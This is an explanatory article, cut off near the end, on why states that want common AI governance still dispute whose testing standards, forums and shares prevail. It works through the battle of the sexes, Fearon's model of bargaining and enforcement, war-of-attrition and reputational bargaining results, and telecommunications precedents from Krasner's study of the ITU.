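# Conflict among states over whose AI rules, forums and shares prevail

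## States that want agreement but not the same one

Governments that all want a common arrangement for artificial intelligence (AI) can still fail to agree on one, because every possible arrangement gives some of them more of the gains than others. This disagreement over which of several mutually acceptable agreements to adopt is called distributional conflict. It is a separate obstacle from the fear that other states will cheat and from a lack of common interest.

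Suppose that two powers each run safety tests on new AI models before release, to find out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or make a weapon. Both gain if they test in the same way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for AI institutions modelled on nuclear ones, points out that developers do not want to arrange a different kind of access for every government, or to sit through several rounds of tests that yield the same evidence. With one standard, officials in each country could also read the other's results. But each power would like the common standard to be its own, because the other power would then have to pay for the conversion. Its own companies already comply with that standard, its testers know how to apply it, and its officials would have the most influence over later revisions.

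### The battle of the sexes

The standard game-theory model of this situation is the battle of the sexes. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced it in 1957 with the story of a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. In the version below, powers A and B choose at the same time. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B accepts A's standard | B insists on its own |
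|---|---|---|
| **A insists on its own** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A accepts B's standard** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose two powers each have their own standard. If both adopt the same one, the power whose standard it is gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both keep their own, or each switches to the other's, they end up with two standards and both get nothing.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. If both use A's standard, B gets 1 and would get 0 by switching to its own, so neither B nor A has a reason to switch. The same holds, with the roles reversed, if both use B's standard.

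In a third equilibrium, each power leaves its choice to chance. Let *q* be the probability that B insists. If A insists, it gets 2 whenever B gives way, which is 2(1 − *q*) on average. If A gives way, it gets 1 whenever B insists, which is *q* on average. A will randomise only if the two options are equally good, so 2(1 − *q*) = *q*, and *q* = 2/3. By symmetry, A also insists with probability 2/3. They settle on A's standard with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and on B's with the same probability, so they match only 4/9 of the time. Each expects 2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3, which is less than the 1 it would get by agreeing to use the other's standard.

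The result does not depend on the numbers. If a power values its own standard at *a* and the other's at *b*, with *a* larger, each insists with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*) and expects *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is always less than *b*. The numbers do affect how often the two powers match. With the payoffs of 3 and 2 that MathWorld's *Battle of the Sexes* uses, the players match 48% of the time. With payoffs of 10 and 1, they match about one time in six, because both insist more often when *a* is larger relative to *b*.

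The better-known prisoner's dilemma describes a different difficulty, in which states are tempted to cheat on an agreement. Suppose the two powers have already agreed on a standard, and skipping its tests would let a country's companies release models sooner. As the political scientist Kenneth Oye describes the dilemma in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, each side most prefers to cheat while the other complies, then for both to comply, then for both to cheat, and least of all to comply alone. In a single round, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat, although both would have preferred mutual compliance. Inspections and the threat of retaliation can help with that problem. They do little for powers in the battle of the sexes, which would keep to a common standard once they had one but cannot agree on which to adopt. Duncan Snidal complained in *Coordination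 versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) that scholars tended to treat the dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, and Stephen Krasner later argued in *Global Communications and National Power* that conflicts over terms are the more common kind.

### What can settle the choice

Which standard wins must depend on something outside the matrix, and the most obvious candidate is timing. If A passes its standard into law, and companies build their products around it before B decides, B can get 1 by matching A or 0 by not matching. It will take the 1, and A gets 2. Observers of European regulation call a version of this the Brussels effect, in which the EU regulates first and others follow. The British think tank Chatham House finds that the effect has yet to appear in AI, and that many governments which might have copied the EU have turned away from hard regulation or towards bilateral ties with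 the United States or China. A first mover wins only if the others lose by not matching, and a government that can attract investment without European-style rules may not lose much. *AI regulation*, a study of competition between regulators, describes four possible outcomes. Two would bring common rules (harmonisation, or one power imposing its own) and two would not (several local regimes, or a fragmented internet).

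A public commitment can have the same effect as an early move. A leader who has promised at home never to accept the foreign standard will lose political support by accepting it. If that loss is 1.5, the foreign standard is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 to that leader, which is worse than no agreement, so the other side does better to give way. A statute has a similar effect. The European Commission, for example, cannot bargain away parts of the AI Act that only the European Parliament and the member states can amend. But both sides may commit themselves before either has heard the other, and then neither can retreat.

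Sometimes one option stands out from the rest. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed the idea, called this a focal point. In experiments, people tend to pick options with a distinctive feature, such as being unique, central or extreme. An existing international text might serve as a focal point for AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes how European standards bodies could adopt work from international ones such as ISO and IEC, where China is also very active, which would make parts of the rules consistent across borders. But a focal point has to stand out to both sides. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) formalises the idea and guarantees a unique focal point only under the strong assumptions that players find the same things salient and break ties in the same way. An American official may well think first of the risk framework that the US standards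 agency NIST published in 2023, while a Chinese official may well think first of China's national standards.

States that meet repeatedly can alternate between the two standards, which would give each power 1.5 per round on average, compared with 2/3 when both gamble. *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems* (Lau and Mui, 2005) shows that players can start alternating without arranging it beforehand. They choose at random until their choices happen to match, and take turns from then on. Turn-taking helps by reducing both conflict over who wins and failures to match. It works well for chairing a committee or hosting a summit, but less well for a testing standard, because laboratories and companies would have to rebuild their procedures at every change, and the power that goes first may refuse to switch when its turn ends.

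Compensation avoids the changeover. If both states use A's standard and A transfers 0.5 to B, each ends up with 1.5 immediately. The transfer can be money, chips, access to models or training for officials. The conflict remains, because any transfer between 0 and 2 leaves both at least as well off as having no agreement, and they still have to settle the amount. But states can split a difference over an amount more easily than a difference between two standards.

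### Rules, forums and shares

The testing standard illustrates only part of what states dispute. They disagree over AI rules, forums and shares, and can agree on one of these while disputing another.

*Rules* set out what developers and governments must do and what counts as proof that they have done it. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), jurisdictions already emphasize different aspects of safety, such as capability thresholds, access controls or human oversight, and set different standards of evidence. A safety report that satisfies one regulator may therefore need substantial changes before it satisfies another.

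*Forums* are the institutions and meeting series in which states discuss or make the rules. Their membership, voting and choice of chair affect the outcome. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, argues that hosting the talks is a source of power because precedents form there. It gives the example of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, whose influence on AI governance exceeds its technological weight. António Costa, the president of the European Council, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the UN should play a "central role" in setting global AI standards (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, 2026).

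*Shares* concern who gets the compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI), the models and the income. The matrix fits shares less well than rules or forums, because a common standard is more valuable when others use it too, whereas a chip that goes to one country is not available to another. Shares still matter to the other two disputes, because they can serve as compensation and because a state with little compute of its own has more to lose by staying outside an agreement. Euronews' *US vs China* (2026) describes the EU as being in that position. It wants to depend less on the American and Chinese blocs, but lacks the chips, infrastructure and home-grown models to compete with them on equal terms.

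In late 2026 the United States is the most reluctant of the three large powers. At talks in Shenzhen in November, President Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Washington prefers direct dealings with Beijing and its own coalition on AI supply chains, Pax Silica. At the same talks, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for cooperation on safety and for keeping the technology under human control. China is also promoting a new body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The EU has binding rules at home and is pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

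### What a two-by-two game leaves out

The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, calls games such as the battle of the sexes "minimal models" of bargaining. They capture its core, where the parties prefer any of several agreements to none but rank those agreements differently. They leave out most of what negotiators spend their time on.

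A testing agreement has to specify which models it covers, who tests them, how long before release, who sees the results and what happens after a failure, so there are hundreds of possible mixtures of state A's standard and state B's. If A cares most about which models the agreement covers and B about who sees the results, each can have its way on the point it values, and both may do better than by splitting every difference. They then bargain over the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements from which no state can gain without another losing. But a compromise that takes half its tests from each side may be a worse standard than either original.

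Both players can also see all the payoffs in the matrix, but a real government knows only its own and has reasons to misstate them. Suppose A convinces B that it would rather have no agreement than B's standard, so B believes A's payoff from that standard is −1 instead of 1. B then expects A to insist on its own standard whatever B does, so B's best choice is to accept it. A gets 2 whether or not it told the truth. But if the payoff really is −1, and B feels the same about A's standard, both insist on their own and reach no agreement, however skillfully they bargain. This situation is called deadlock, and it occurs when at least one state prefers no agreement to any agreement the other would accept.

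A bluff and a deadlock can look the same from outside. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that after a summit with Xi in September 2026, Trump said of American and Chinese work on AI, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot". He could have been stating a final position or opening a negotiation. Oye advises analysts who observe conflict to consider deadlock before asking why states missed a common interest, and the American statements on global regulation fit deadlock well enough. But Trump and Xi also agreed at that summit to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so the US does not refuse every arrangement. Uuk notes that EU officials hope Trump's losses in the midterm elections will make a pact more likely, which makes sense only if they think the American position can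 change.

Finally, real negotiations take time, whereas in the matrix the powers choose once and a mismatch is final. States make offers and counteroffers, or hold out for the other to concede, and they go without the benefits of an agreement until they reach one. The side that loses less by waiting has the advantage. Most agreements also tempt states to cheat after signing. Fearon therefore argues that states usually face both a battle of the sexes and a prisoner's dilemma, rather than one or the other. They first bargain over the terms, then face the problem of enforcing them. His model links the two phases and shows that a longer future, which makes cheating less attractive, can also delay agreement.

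## How a longer future can delay agreement: Fearon's model

Theorists of international cooperation used to think that a long future helped states cooperate. If two states expect to deal with each other for decades, cheating today puts decades of benefits at risk, and the threat of retaliation can keep both to their word. These theorists call the weight states give to later payoffs the shadow of the future. Fearon accepts their argument for states that have already made an agreement. But he argues that while states are still bargaining, a long future also gives each one a reason to hold out for its own terms, because those terms will apply for longer.

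### Two states and two deals

The model has two states and a scale from 0 to 1, where each point *z* represents an agreement. Under agreement *z*, state 1 gains *z* a year and state 2 gains 1 − *z*, so one state loses whatever the other gains from a move along the scale. Only two agreements are feasible, *x* and *y*. Since *x* is larger, state 1 wants *x* and state 2 wants *y*. If the dispute is over how to test AI models, *x* could stand for state 1's standard and *y* for state 2's. Real negotiators have more options, as Fearon acknowledges, but a government has to win over its own ministries and interest groups for every new offer, and that may be so difficult that it makes no new offers.

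The game begins with the bargaining phase, in which each state holds out for its preferred deal until one concedes. While they hold out, state 1 loses *c*₁ a year and state 2 loses *c*₂. These are their costs of no agreement, and Fearon counts the state with the lower cost as more powerful. Game theorists call such a contest a war of attrition. The biologist John Maynard Smith devised this model in 1974 to study conflicts between animals, and economists later applied it to price wars, as *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (1988) recounts.

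Once a state concedes, the enforcement phase begins as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each state receives its share as long as both comply. A state that cheats on a compliant partner gains *a* per year, which is more than any share it could get by complying. The partner takes time *D*, the detection lag, to notice and respond. After that, the states never cooperate again and go back to losing *c*₁ and *c*₂ respectively. This punishment is harsher than most real ones, but Fearon chose it for convenience and says that no important result depends on it.

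Both states discount future payoffs at the rate *r*. If *r* is 0.1, a benefit a year away is worth about 10 percent less than the same benefit today, and a permanent flow of 1 a year is worth 1/*r*, or 10. When *r* is low, future payoffs count for more, which is called a long "shadow of the future".

### Which deals would hold

How the states bargain depends on what they expect to happen afterwards, so the enforcement phase has to come first in the analysis. If state 1 complies with deal *z* forever, it gets a stream worth *z*/*r*. If it cheats, it gets *a* a year until the other side reacts and then loses *c*₁ a year forever. The present value of cheating is

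(1/*r*)[*a*(1 − e^(−*rD*)) − *c*₁e^(−*rD*)],

where e^(−*rD*) is today's value of one unit received after the lag. State 1 complies if *z*/*r* is at least this large. Multiplying by *r* and rearranging gives e^(−*rD*) ≥ (*a* − *z*)/(*a* + *c*₁), and taking logarithms gives

*rD* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*₁)/(*a* − *z*)].

State 2's condition has its own cost and its own share, 1 − *z*:

*rD* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*₂)/(*a* − 1 + *z*)].

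A deal holds only if both states would comply, so *rD* can be at most the smaller of the two right-hand sides. Patience and quick detection make a deal easier to enforce, as cooperation theorists had said, and so do small gains from cheating and high costs of no agreement. Between equally powerful states, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce than an even one because the state with the smaller share has more reason to cheat.

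Suppose that each state loses 0.5 a year without an agreement, that a state that cheats gains 1.5 a year, and that detection takes one year. In one dispute the winner would get 0.6 a year and the loser 0.4, and in another they would get 0.9 and 0.1. The 60/40 deals hold if the discount rate *r* is no higher than ln(2/1.1), or about 0.60. The 90/10 deals hold only up to ln(2/1.4), or about 0.36. At a discount rate of 0.5, states could enforce a 60/40 deal but not a 90/10 one. At 0.7 they could enforce neither, nor even an equal split, which has a limit of 0.69.

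States that expect both deals to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously. Either can hold out forever, or sign whatever the other proposes without intending to comply. Fearon expects such states to discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign vague agreements for other political purposes, or not talk at all.

If only one of the two deals would hold, there is again nothing to bargain over, and in any efficient equilibrium the state that dislikes this deal accepts it at once. This can favour the state with less to lose from having no agreement. Suppose the deals are split 60/40, the discount rate is 0.5, and the cost of no agreement is 0.1 for state 1 and 1 for state 2. State 1 would cheat on a deal that gave it 0.4, because ln(1.6/1.1) is 0.37, which is below the discount rate. State 2 would comply with the same share, because ln(2.5/1.1) is 0.82, which is above it. Only state 1's preferred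 deal can last, so state 2 has to accept it or have no agreement.

So states bargain seriously only over deals that they expect to hold. Fearon calls this a selection effect, and it complicates the use of historical evidence. Someone who studies long negotiations will probably find diplomats who argued about terms and worried little about cheating. But if fear of cheating is strong enough, there are no serious negotiations to study. Fearon cites a related argument by George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom that states also choose how demanding an agreement is, and commit only to what they can enforce. To limit the bias, Fearon suggests following a whole issue, such as arms control, over a long period and asking whether leaders believed they were giving up large benefits because they could not monitor each other.

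Better monitoring can also replace the problem of enforcing a deal with the problem of agreeing on one. In the example, when the discount rate is 0.7, cutting the detection lag to six months lowers *rD* to 0.35, which is just low enough for the 90/10 deals to hold. The two states had no reason to negotiate before. Now they do, but each also has a reason to hold out for its own terms.

### How long the states hold out

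When both deals would hold, each state gets *x* − *y* more a year if it wins than if it concedes. The present value of that difference, (*x* − *y*)/*r*, is the prize. While it waits, state 1 loses *y* + *c*₁ a year, because it forgoes the *y* it would receive after conceding and bears the cost *c*₁ of having no agreement. State 2 loses 1 − *x* + *c*₂ a year.

Fearon looks at equilibria in which the contest may last some time. In these, neither state can have a date for conceding that the other is able to foresee. If state 1 knew that state 2 would give in next month, it would simply wait. Each state therefore picks its moment at random and, as in the battle of the sexes, must be indifferent between its options, here conceding now and waiting slightly longer. Let *h*₂ be the rate at which state 2 concedes, meaning its chance of giving in during a short interval, divided by the length of the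 interval, if it has not given in already. State 1 is indifferent when the expected gain from waiting equals the cost:

*h*₂(*x* − *y*)/*r* = *y* + *c*₁, so *h*₂ = *r*(*y* + *c*₁)/(*x* − *y*).

The same reasoning for state 2 gives state 1's rate of conceding:

*h*₁ = *r*(1 − *x* + *c*₂)/(*x* − *y*).

Neither rate changes over time. A state that has held out for ten years is as likely to give in next month as it was in the first month. Agreement comes as soon as either state concedes, so the two rates add up, and the mean delay is 1 divided by their sum:

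mean delay = (*x* − *y*)/(*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)]).

With the costs from the earlier example, the mean delays are as follows.

| Discount rate | 60/40 deals | 90/10 deals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.6 years | 33 years |
| 0.1 | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
| 0.5 | 0.2 years | Deals would not hold |
| 0.7 | Deals would not hold | Deals would not hold |

With the 60/40 deals, reducing the discount rate *r* from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the prize from 2 to 10, while each state still loses 0.9 for every year it waits. If the other side still conceded at the old rate of 0.45 a year, each state would do better to hold out, and neither would give in. The states are again indifferent between holding out and conceding only when each concedes at a rate of 0.09 a year, which makes the average wait five times as long. As *r* approaches zero, the mean delay grows without limit.

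Disputes vary widely around these averages. Even in the worst case in the table, about a quarter would end within ten years. In a milder case that Fearon gives, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, measured relative to no agreement, and states discount the future by 10 percent a year. They then settle within a year 63 percent of the time. Fearon predicts that damaging stalemates will be more common when the future is long, not that they will always occur.

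The delay is also shorter when states lose more each year they go without an agreement. If each state in the 90/10 dispute lost 2 a year instead of 0.5, the mean delay at a discount rate of 0.1 would fall from 6.7 years to 1.9. The detection lag determines whether the states have something to bargain about, but it does not appear in the formula for the delay and has no effect on how long they take to agree.

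### Agreements that will not last

Even patient states have a short future together if the gains from cooperating will soon run out. Central banks that agree to prop up a currency, for example, will succeed or fail within a limited time. Fearon shows that states settle sooner, on average, when the gains will end sooner, because a state that holds out uses up the time it would have to enjoy a better deal.

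If states hardly discount the future and the gains end after *H* years, the prize at time *t* is (*x* − *y*)(*H* − *t*). The prize shrinks as the end approaches, while what each state loses per year of waiting stays the same, so both states concede at an increasing rate. The mean delay is *H*(*x* − *y*)/(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂). With ten years of gains to share, the 60/40 dispute takes a year on average and the 90/10 dispute takes four. With two years of gains, they take about ten weeks and ten months.

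If states know the end date, they have no reason to comply on the last day, and so perhaps none on the day before. Fearon gives this problem little weight because it can disappear if the states are unsure of the exact date.

Similarly, when states think outside events are likely to overturn an agreement, they discount the future heavily and settle quickly. (The article prints "low" discount rates here, but the argument requires high ones.) By contrast, Fearon suggests that the stronger and more lasting states expect an international regime to be, the harder they may find it to agree on its design. Letting the first agreement expire after a few years lowers the stakes only if states expect to start afresh when it does. If companies and laboratories will have built everything around the first standard by then, the stakes are nearly as high as before.

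Talks among many states add a pressure to settle. If one state holds out, the others may make a deal without it, and Fearon treats this risk as equivalent to a higher discount rate. Adding an 8 percent yearly risk of exclusion to a discount rate of 0.02 would then have about the same effect as raising the rate to 0.1, and would cut the mean delay in the 60/40 dispute from 5.6 years to 1.1. A state does not face this pressure if the others cannot make a deal without it.

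### What the delay costs

Patient states wait longer in this model, but they also mind waiting less. These two effects cancel exactly. If agreement arrives at a constant rate *h*, the average value today of one unit received at the moment of agreement is

E[e^(−*rT*)] = *h*/(*h* + *r*),

where *T* is the delay. Putting in the sum of the two rates of conceding for *h* gives 1 − (*x* − *y*)/(1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂), from which *r* has vanished. In the example this is 0.9 for the 60/40 deals and 0.6 for the 90/10 deals. The states lose 10 percent of the discounted value of agreement in one dispute and 40 percent in the other, however patient they are.

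A deal is worth 1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ a year more to the two states together than no agreement. Their expected joint loss from delay is therefore (*x* − *y*)/*r*, which equals the whole prize they are fighting over. On average, each state does no better than if it had conceded on the first day.

By the states' own accounting, a longer shadow of the future does not increase the proportion of the gains that they lose. But it does harm anyone who suffers each year that there is no agreement and whose losses the negotiators do not count. If each year without common safety rules brings a 1 percent chance of an accident in some third country, the chance of an accident before agreement in the 90/10 dispute rises from about 6 percent at a discount rate of 0.1 to 25 percent at 0.02. The practical importance of Fearon's result depends heavily on whether harm accumulates with each year of delay.

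### Which state gives in

Each state's rate of conceding depends on the other state's cost of no agreement. Each has to concede at the rate that keeps the other indifferent between waiting and conceding, and a state that loses a lot by waiting will wait only if its opponent is likely to give in soon. So, oddly, the state with the lower cost concedes faster. If state 1's cost is 0.25 and state 2's is 0.75, then in the 60/40 dispute at a discount rate of 0.1, state 1 concedes at a rate of 0.575 a year and state 2 at 0.325, which means state 1 gives in first 64 percent of the time.

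Game theorists have criticized this for decades. Gieczewski (2023), in *Evolving Wars of Attrition*, calls it an implausible prediction and considers the drawn-out equilibrium a sensible choice only when the two sides are alike. Fearon mentions that the same game has other equilibria, in which one state gives in at the outset, either certainly or with some probability. His formula gives the mean delay only for disputes that the states do not settle immediately, and the model does not determine how often states settle immediately.

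Several theorists have studied which equilibrium survives when the game is made more realistic. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2021), in *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information*, let payoffs vary at random over time and find that the drawn-out equilibrium is fragile when the two sides would get different payoffs from quitting. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, show that it can survive such a difference, using an example of two firms in a declining market that hold out against each other although one would recover more by closing down. But when the sides differ, they no longer concede at a steady rate, and instead give in with some probability only at particular market conditions.

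In Gieczewski's model, conditions shift in favour of one side or the other, as public opinion might during a long protest. Each side holds out until conditions become bad enough, then surrenders. The game has only one equilibrium, in which the side that loses less by holding out is more likely to win. If conditions change extremely slowly, the stronger side wins at once. Evenly matched sides still fight, but they waste about half of the prize instead of all of it.

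Delay therefore looks most likely between rivals of similar strength. In most of these later models, when one state clearly has less to lose, its rival gives way early.

### When states do not know each other's costs

So far each state has known exactly what the other loses by waiting, which Fearon himself calls an implausibly strong assumption. In a second version of the model, each state knows only its own cost. The feasible deals are *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so the winner takes everything, and each state's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 2. In equilibrium, a state with cost *c* plans to hold out until

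*t*(*c*) = (1/*r*) ln[*c*/(2(*c* − 1))].

At a discount rate of 0.1, a state with a cost of 2 concedes immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 waits four years, and one with a cost of 1.1 waits seventeen. The state with the lower cost now holds out longer and wins, which removes the odd result of the first version. A state cannot prove that it has little to lose just by saying so, but it can by waiting for years, because only a state with a low cost will find that worthwhile.

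Fearon gives the mean time to agreement as (ln 8 − 1)/*r*, or roughly 1/*r*. This appears to be a slip, because the figure is the mean of the later of the two states' planned dates for conceding, and agreement comes at the earlier one. The chance that a given state is still holding out at time *t* is e^(−*rt*)/(2 − e^(−*rt*)), and negotiations continue only while both states hold out. Squaring this chance and integrating over all *t* gives a mean of (1 − ln 2)/*r*, or about 0.31/*r*. At a discount rate of 0.1, the states take 3.1 years on average to agree, rather than 10.8. The delay is still proportional to 1/*r*, so the main conclusion stands.

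The corrected figure is close to the delay in the first version. If both states had a known cost of 1.5, the middle of the range, the mean delay would be 1/(3*r*), or 3.3 years. Uncertainty about costs makes the outcome more sensible but doesn't much change how long the contest lasts.

Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, prove that a war of attrition with private information still generally has a continuum of equilibria in which two sides with the same prospects behave differently. Fearon's rule is the equilibrium in which both sides follow the same plan.

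Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, removes the surplus equilibria with small changes to the game. In one variant, each player has a tiny chance of being unable to quit. In another, the contest has a time limit, after which chance decides the winner. Either change leaves a single equilibrium, and as the change becomes negligible, the player expected to be weaker gives up at the start, even if it is actually stronger. Myatt concludes that the war of attrition "cannot, by itself, explain the existence of delay". When the changes are larger, the player expected to be weaker quits quickly rather than instantly, and players who look almost equally strong still fight. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, adds that greater uncertainty about a player tends to make it stronger. A government may therefore gain by keeping others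 uncertain about how badly it needs a deal.

### When states can offer compromises

The model's most important assumption is that states can choose between only two deals. Fearon admits that bargaining theory doesn't clearly show whether his result would hold if states could also propose deals in between.

The economist Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of bargaining with compromises in 1982. Two players take turns proposing how to divide some gain, and each knows how impatient the other is. The first player can work out what the other would get by refusing and making the next proposal, and offers exactly enough to match it. They therefore agree immediately whatever their discount rates, so a longer future does not delay agreement. With frequent offers, player 1's share is *r*₂/(*r*₁ + *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the players' discount rates, so the more patient side gets more.

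The result is less secure when states' actions during a dispute affect each other's payoffs. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' actions determine their payoffs while they disagree, and find that there can be several equilibria instead of Rubinstein's single one. States without a treaty are in a similar position, since they can build weapons or restrict exports while they negotiate.

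When one side has private information, a longer future can either increase or reduce delay. A seller who does not know how much a buyer will pay would like to start with a high price and lower it gradually, but the buyer can foresee the reductions and wait for them. If the seller can change the price very quickly, it gains almost nothing from starting high and offers a low price at once. This is the Coase conjecture, and it implies that delay disappears as the two sides lose less by waiting, the opposite of what happens in Fearon's model. But it holds only if one side makes all the offers, only the other side has private information, and both know that a deal would benefit them.

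Negotiations between governments seldom meet those conditions. When both sides have private information, every offer reveals something about the side making it, and a conciliatory offer may make that side look weak. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) explains that the threat of being seen as weak can support almost any behaviour in equilibrium, from no trade at all to the most efficient result that private information allows. In some of these equilibria, the delay grows without limit as the discount rate falls.

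*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul 2000) provides the best support for modeling bargaining as a war of attrition. In its model, each player may be stubborn, meaning that it demands a fixed share and never takes less. A flexible player can pretend to be stubborn, but proposing a compromise reveals that it is flexible. Its opponent, who may still be stubborn, then has every reason to stand firm. When both can make offers frequently, compromising is therefore effectively the same as conceding. So although players can propose any division, they stick to their opening demands until one gives in, and the order of offers no longer matters.

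Their formula for the rate of conceding is Fearon's with the costs of no agreement set to zero, but their contest has a last possible date. Each year without a concession makes it more likely that a player really is stubborn, and both players become certain about each other at the same moment. If one would otherwise get there later, it has to concede at the start with some probability to make up the difference.

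This also corrects the odd prediction about which side gives in. In the 60/40 dispute, state 1 loses 0.25 a year and state 2 loses 0.75. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn. State 1 concedes at the faster rate, so if it holds out, state 2 becomes convinced sooner that state 1 is stubborn. For state 1 to become convinced of the same about state 2 by the same time, state 2 must concede on the first day with a probability of about 86 percent. The state that loses more each year therefore usually gives in, and does so immediately. The discount rate doesn't affect this probability, only how long the remaining disputes last, and a lower rate still makes them last longer.

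Abreu and Gul find that delay vanishes and the shares approach those in Rubinstein's model as stubborn players become very rare, provided the range of demands they might make is wide. Whether the war of attrition describes real negotiations therefore depends on how common stubbornness is. It may be fairly common among governments, since statutes and public promises can keep negotiators from conceding. Delay also depends on when players become committed. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a variant by the economist Shinsuke Kambe in which players first choose their demands and then have some chance of becoming committed to them. Because they foresee this risk, they make demands that are just compatible and agree immediately, even if commitment is likely. A government whose position is fixed before the talks begin cannot adjust its demand in this way.

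A state can also offer part of the prize without asking for anything in return. Gieczewski finds that this never helps the conceding state if both sides value every part equally, as they would with a sum of money. Giving up a part can help if the opponent cares about it much more, because the opponent then has less left to fight for. The remaining dispute may still take time to settle.

Some states can walk away to another partner. *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning, 2022) studies a buyer who can go elsewhere when stubborn types are again very rare. There is hardly any delay, but the buyer sometimes leaves when a deal would have been better for both. Among states, this would look like a quick division into separate blocs.

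Other states face several opponents at once. In *Reputational Spillovers* (2026), one player bargains with two others, each of whom can watch both disputes. If that player concedes to one opponent while both disputes are open, the other learns that the player is not stubborn, and the player has to concede there too. A state that negotiates over standards with one power and over chips with another may therefore refuse a concession it could easily accept in the first dispute, because making it would force a concession in the second.

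## Disputes over terms in telecommunications, trade and arms control

Earlier disputes among governments over radio frequencies, tariffs and missiles provide plenty of evidence that disagreement over terms can delay an agreement, but much less evidence that longer time horizons prolong the delay.

### Four disputes over communications

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner compared four kinds of cross-border communication: broadcasting, remote sensing (observing the ground from satellites), use of the radio spectrum, and telecommunications such as telephone and satellite links. He wanted to know why states had built regimes (shared principles, rules and procedures) for some of these and not others.

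In broadcasting, governments disagreed over whether one country could transmit to another's population without permission. Western governments defended the free flow of information, while the Soviet bloc and many developing countries claimed a right to refuse. In a similar dispute over remote sensing, the countries being photographed by satellite wanted a say in who took and sold the pictures. The United States, which launched its first Landsat satellite in 1972, did not want to seek their permission. States did not establish an international regime in either area. Power was very unequal in both, and Krasner concluded that the stronger states had "simply done what they pleased".

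These two cases look more like deadlock than distributional conflict. A country that can already photograph any territory loses almost nothing without an agreement, and may prefer no rules to any rules the others would accept.

The radio spectrum fits the battle of the sexes better. Transmitters that use the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other, so every country gains from some rule about who uses which frequency. Until the 1970s, states settled this with little conflict by registering the frequencies they used with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Then communications satellites made places valuable in geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where a satellite stays over the same point on the ground. Countries with satellites favoured first come, first served. Developing countries, which expected to need places later, wanted the ITU to reserve some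 for them. According to SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, a survey of law relevant to solar power satellites, eight equatorial states went further in 1976 and claimed the orbit above them as their own airspace, but the space powers rejected the claim.

The developing countries had one important advantage in the ITU, which was open to all states and gave each one vote. Ronalds pointed out in *Plugging-in the Third World* that the 1979 world radio conference was the first general one at which they held a majority. By 1988 the ITU had reserved every country at least one orbital position in a limited set of frequencies and left most of the rest to first come, first served, an arrangement that still suited the countries with satellites.

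A later book by Kai-Uwe Schrogl confirmed most of Krasner's account, according to *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger's (1996) review of research on regimes. Schrogl added that the leading countries had accepted egalitarian principles early on because they expected only the detailed rules to matter. Poorer countries then rallied around those principles. But Schrogl also thought the poorer countries would have won no reforms if their material power had not grown.

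In telecommunications, most countries had a national monopoly, and for decades the monopolies largely agreed on connecting their networks and sharing the revenue. Serious conflict began in the 1980s, when new technology made competition practical. The United States broke up its own monopoly in 1984 and pushed other countries to open their markets. Mansouri's *Money, magic, and machines* describes the 1988 revision of the ITU's regulations as part of a new order in which the users of a public utility became consumers. The regime survived but moved towards American terms.

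Krasner found that conflict in both areas started when technology changed which states had power and what states wanted. The same institution had worked with little conflict while states mainly wanted to avoid interference or incompatible networks.

Four cases are too few to separate his explanations. In broadcasting and remote sensing, power was lopsided and states disagreed about basic principles, so either could explain why no regime formed. Larger comparisons suggest that disagreement about principles matters in its own right. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* describes a database of East-West conflicts, compiled at Tübingen, which supported the hypothesis that states cooperate least readily when they dispute values, or goods where each side cares how its share compares with the other's. They cooperate most readily over goods where each side cares only about its own share.

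### Three uses of power

Krasner identified three ways a state can use power to get the agreement it prefers. One is to decide who takes part. Weaker states are often not invited to negotiations, and stronger ones can threaten to go ahead without a reluctant partner. According to Fearon, during the talks on the Single European Act in the 1980s, François Mitterrand and Helmut Kohl raised the prospect of a separate free trade area whenever negotiations with Britain stalled. The countries with satellites could not exclude anyone from the ITU in this way.

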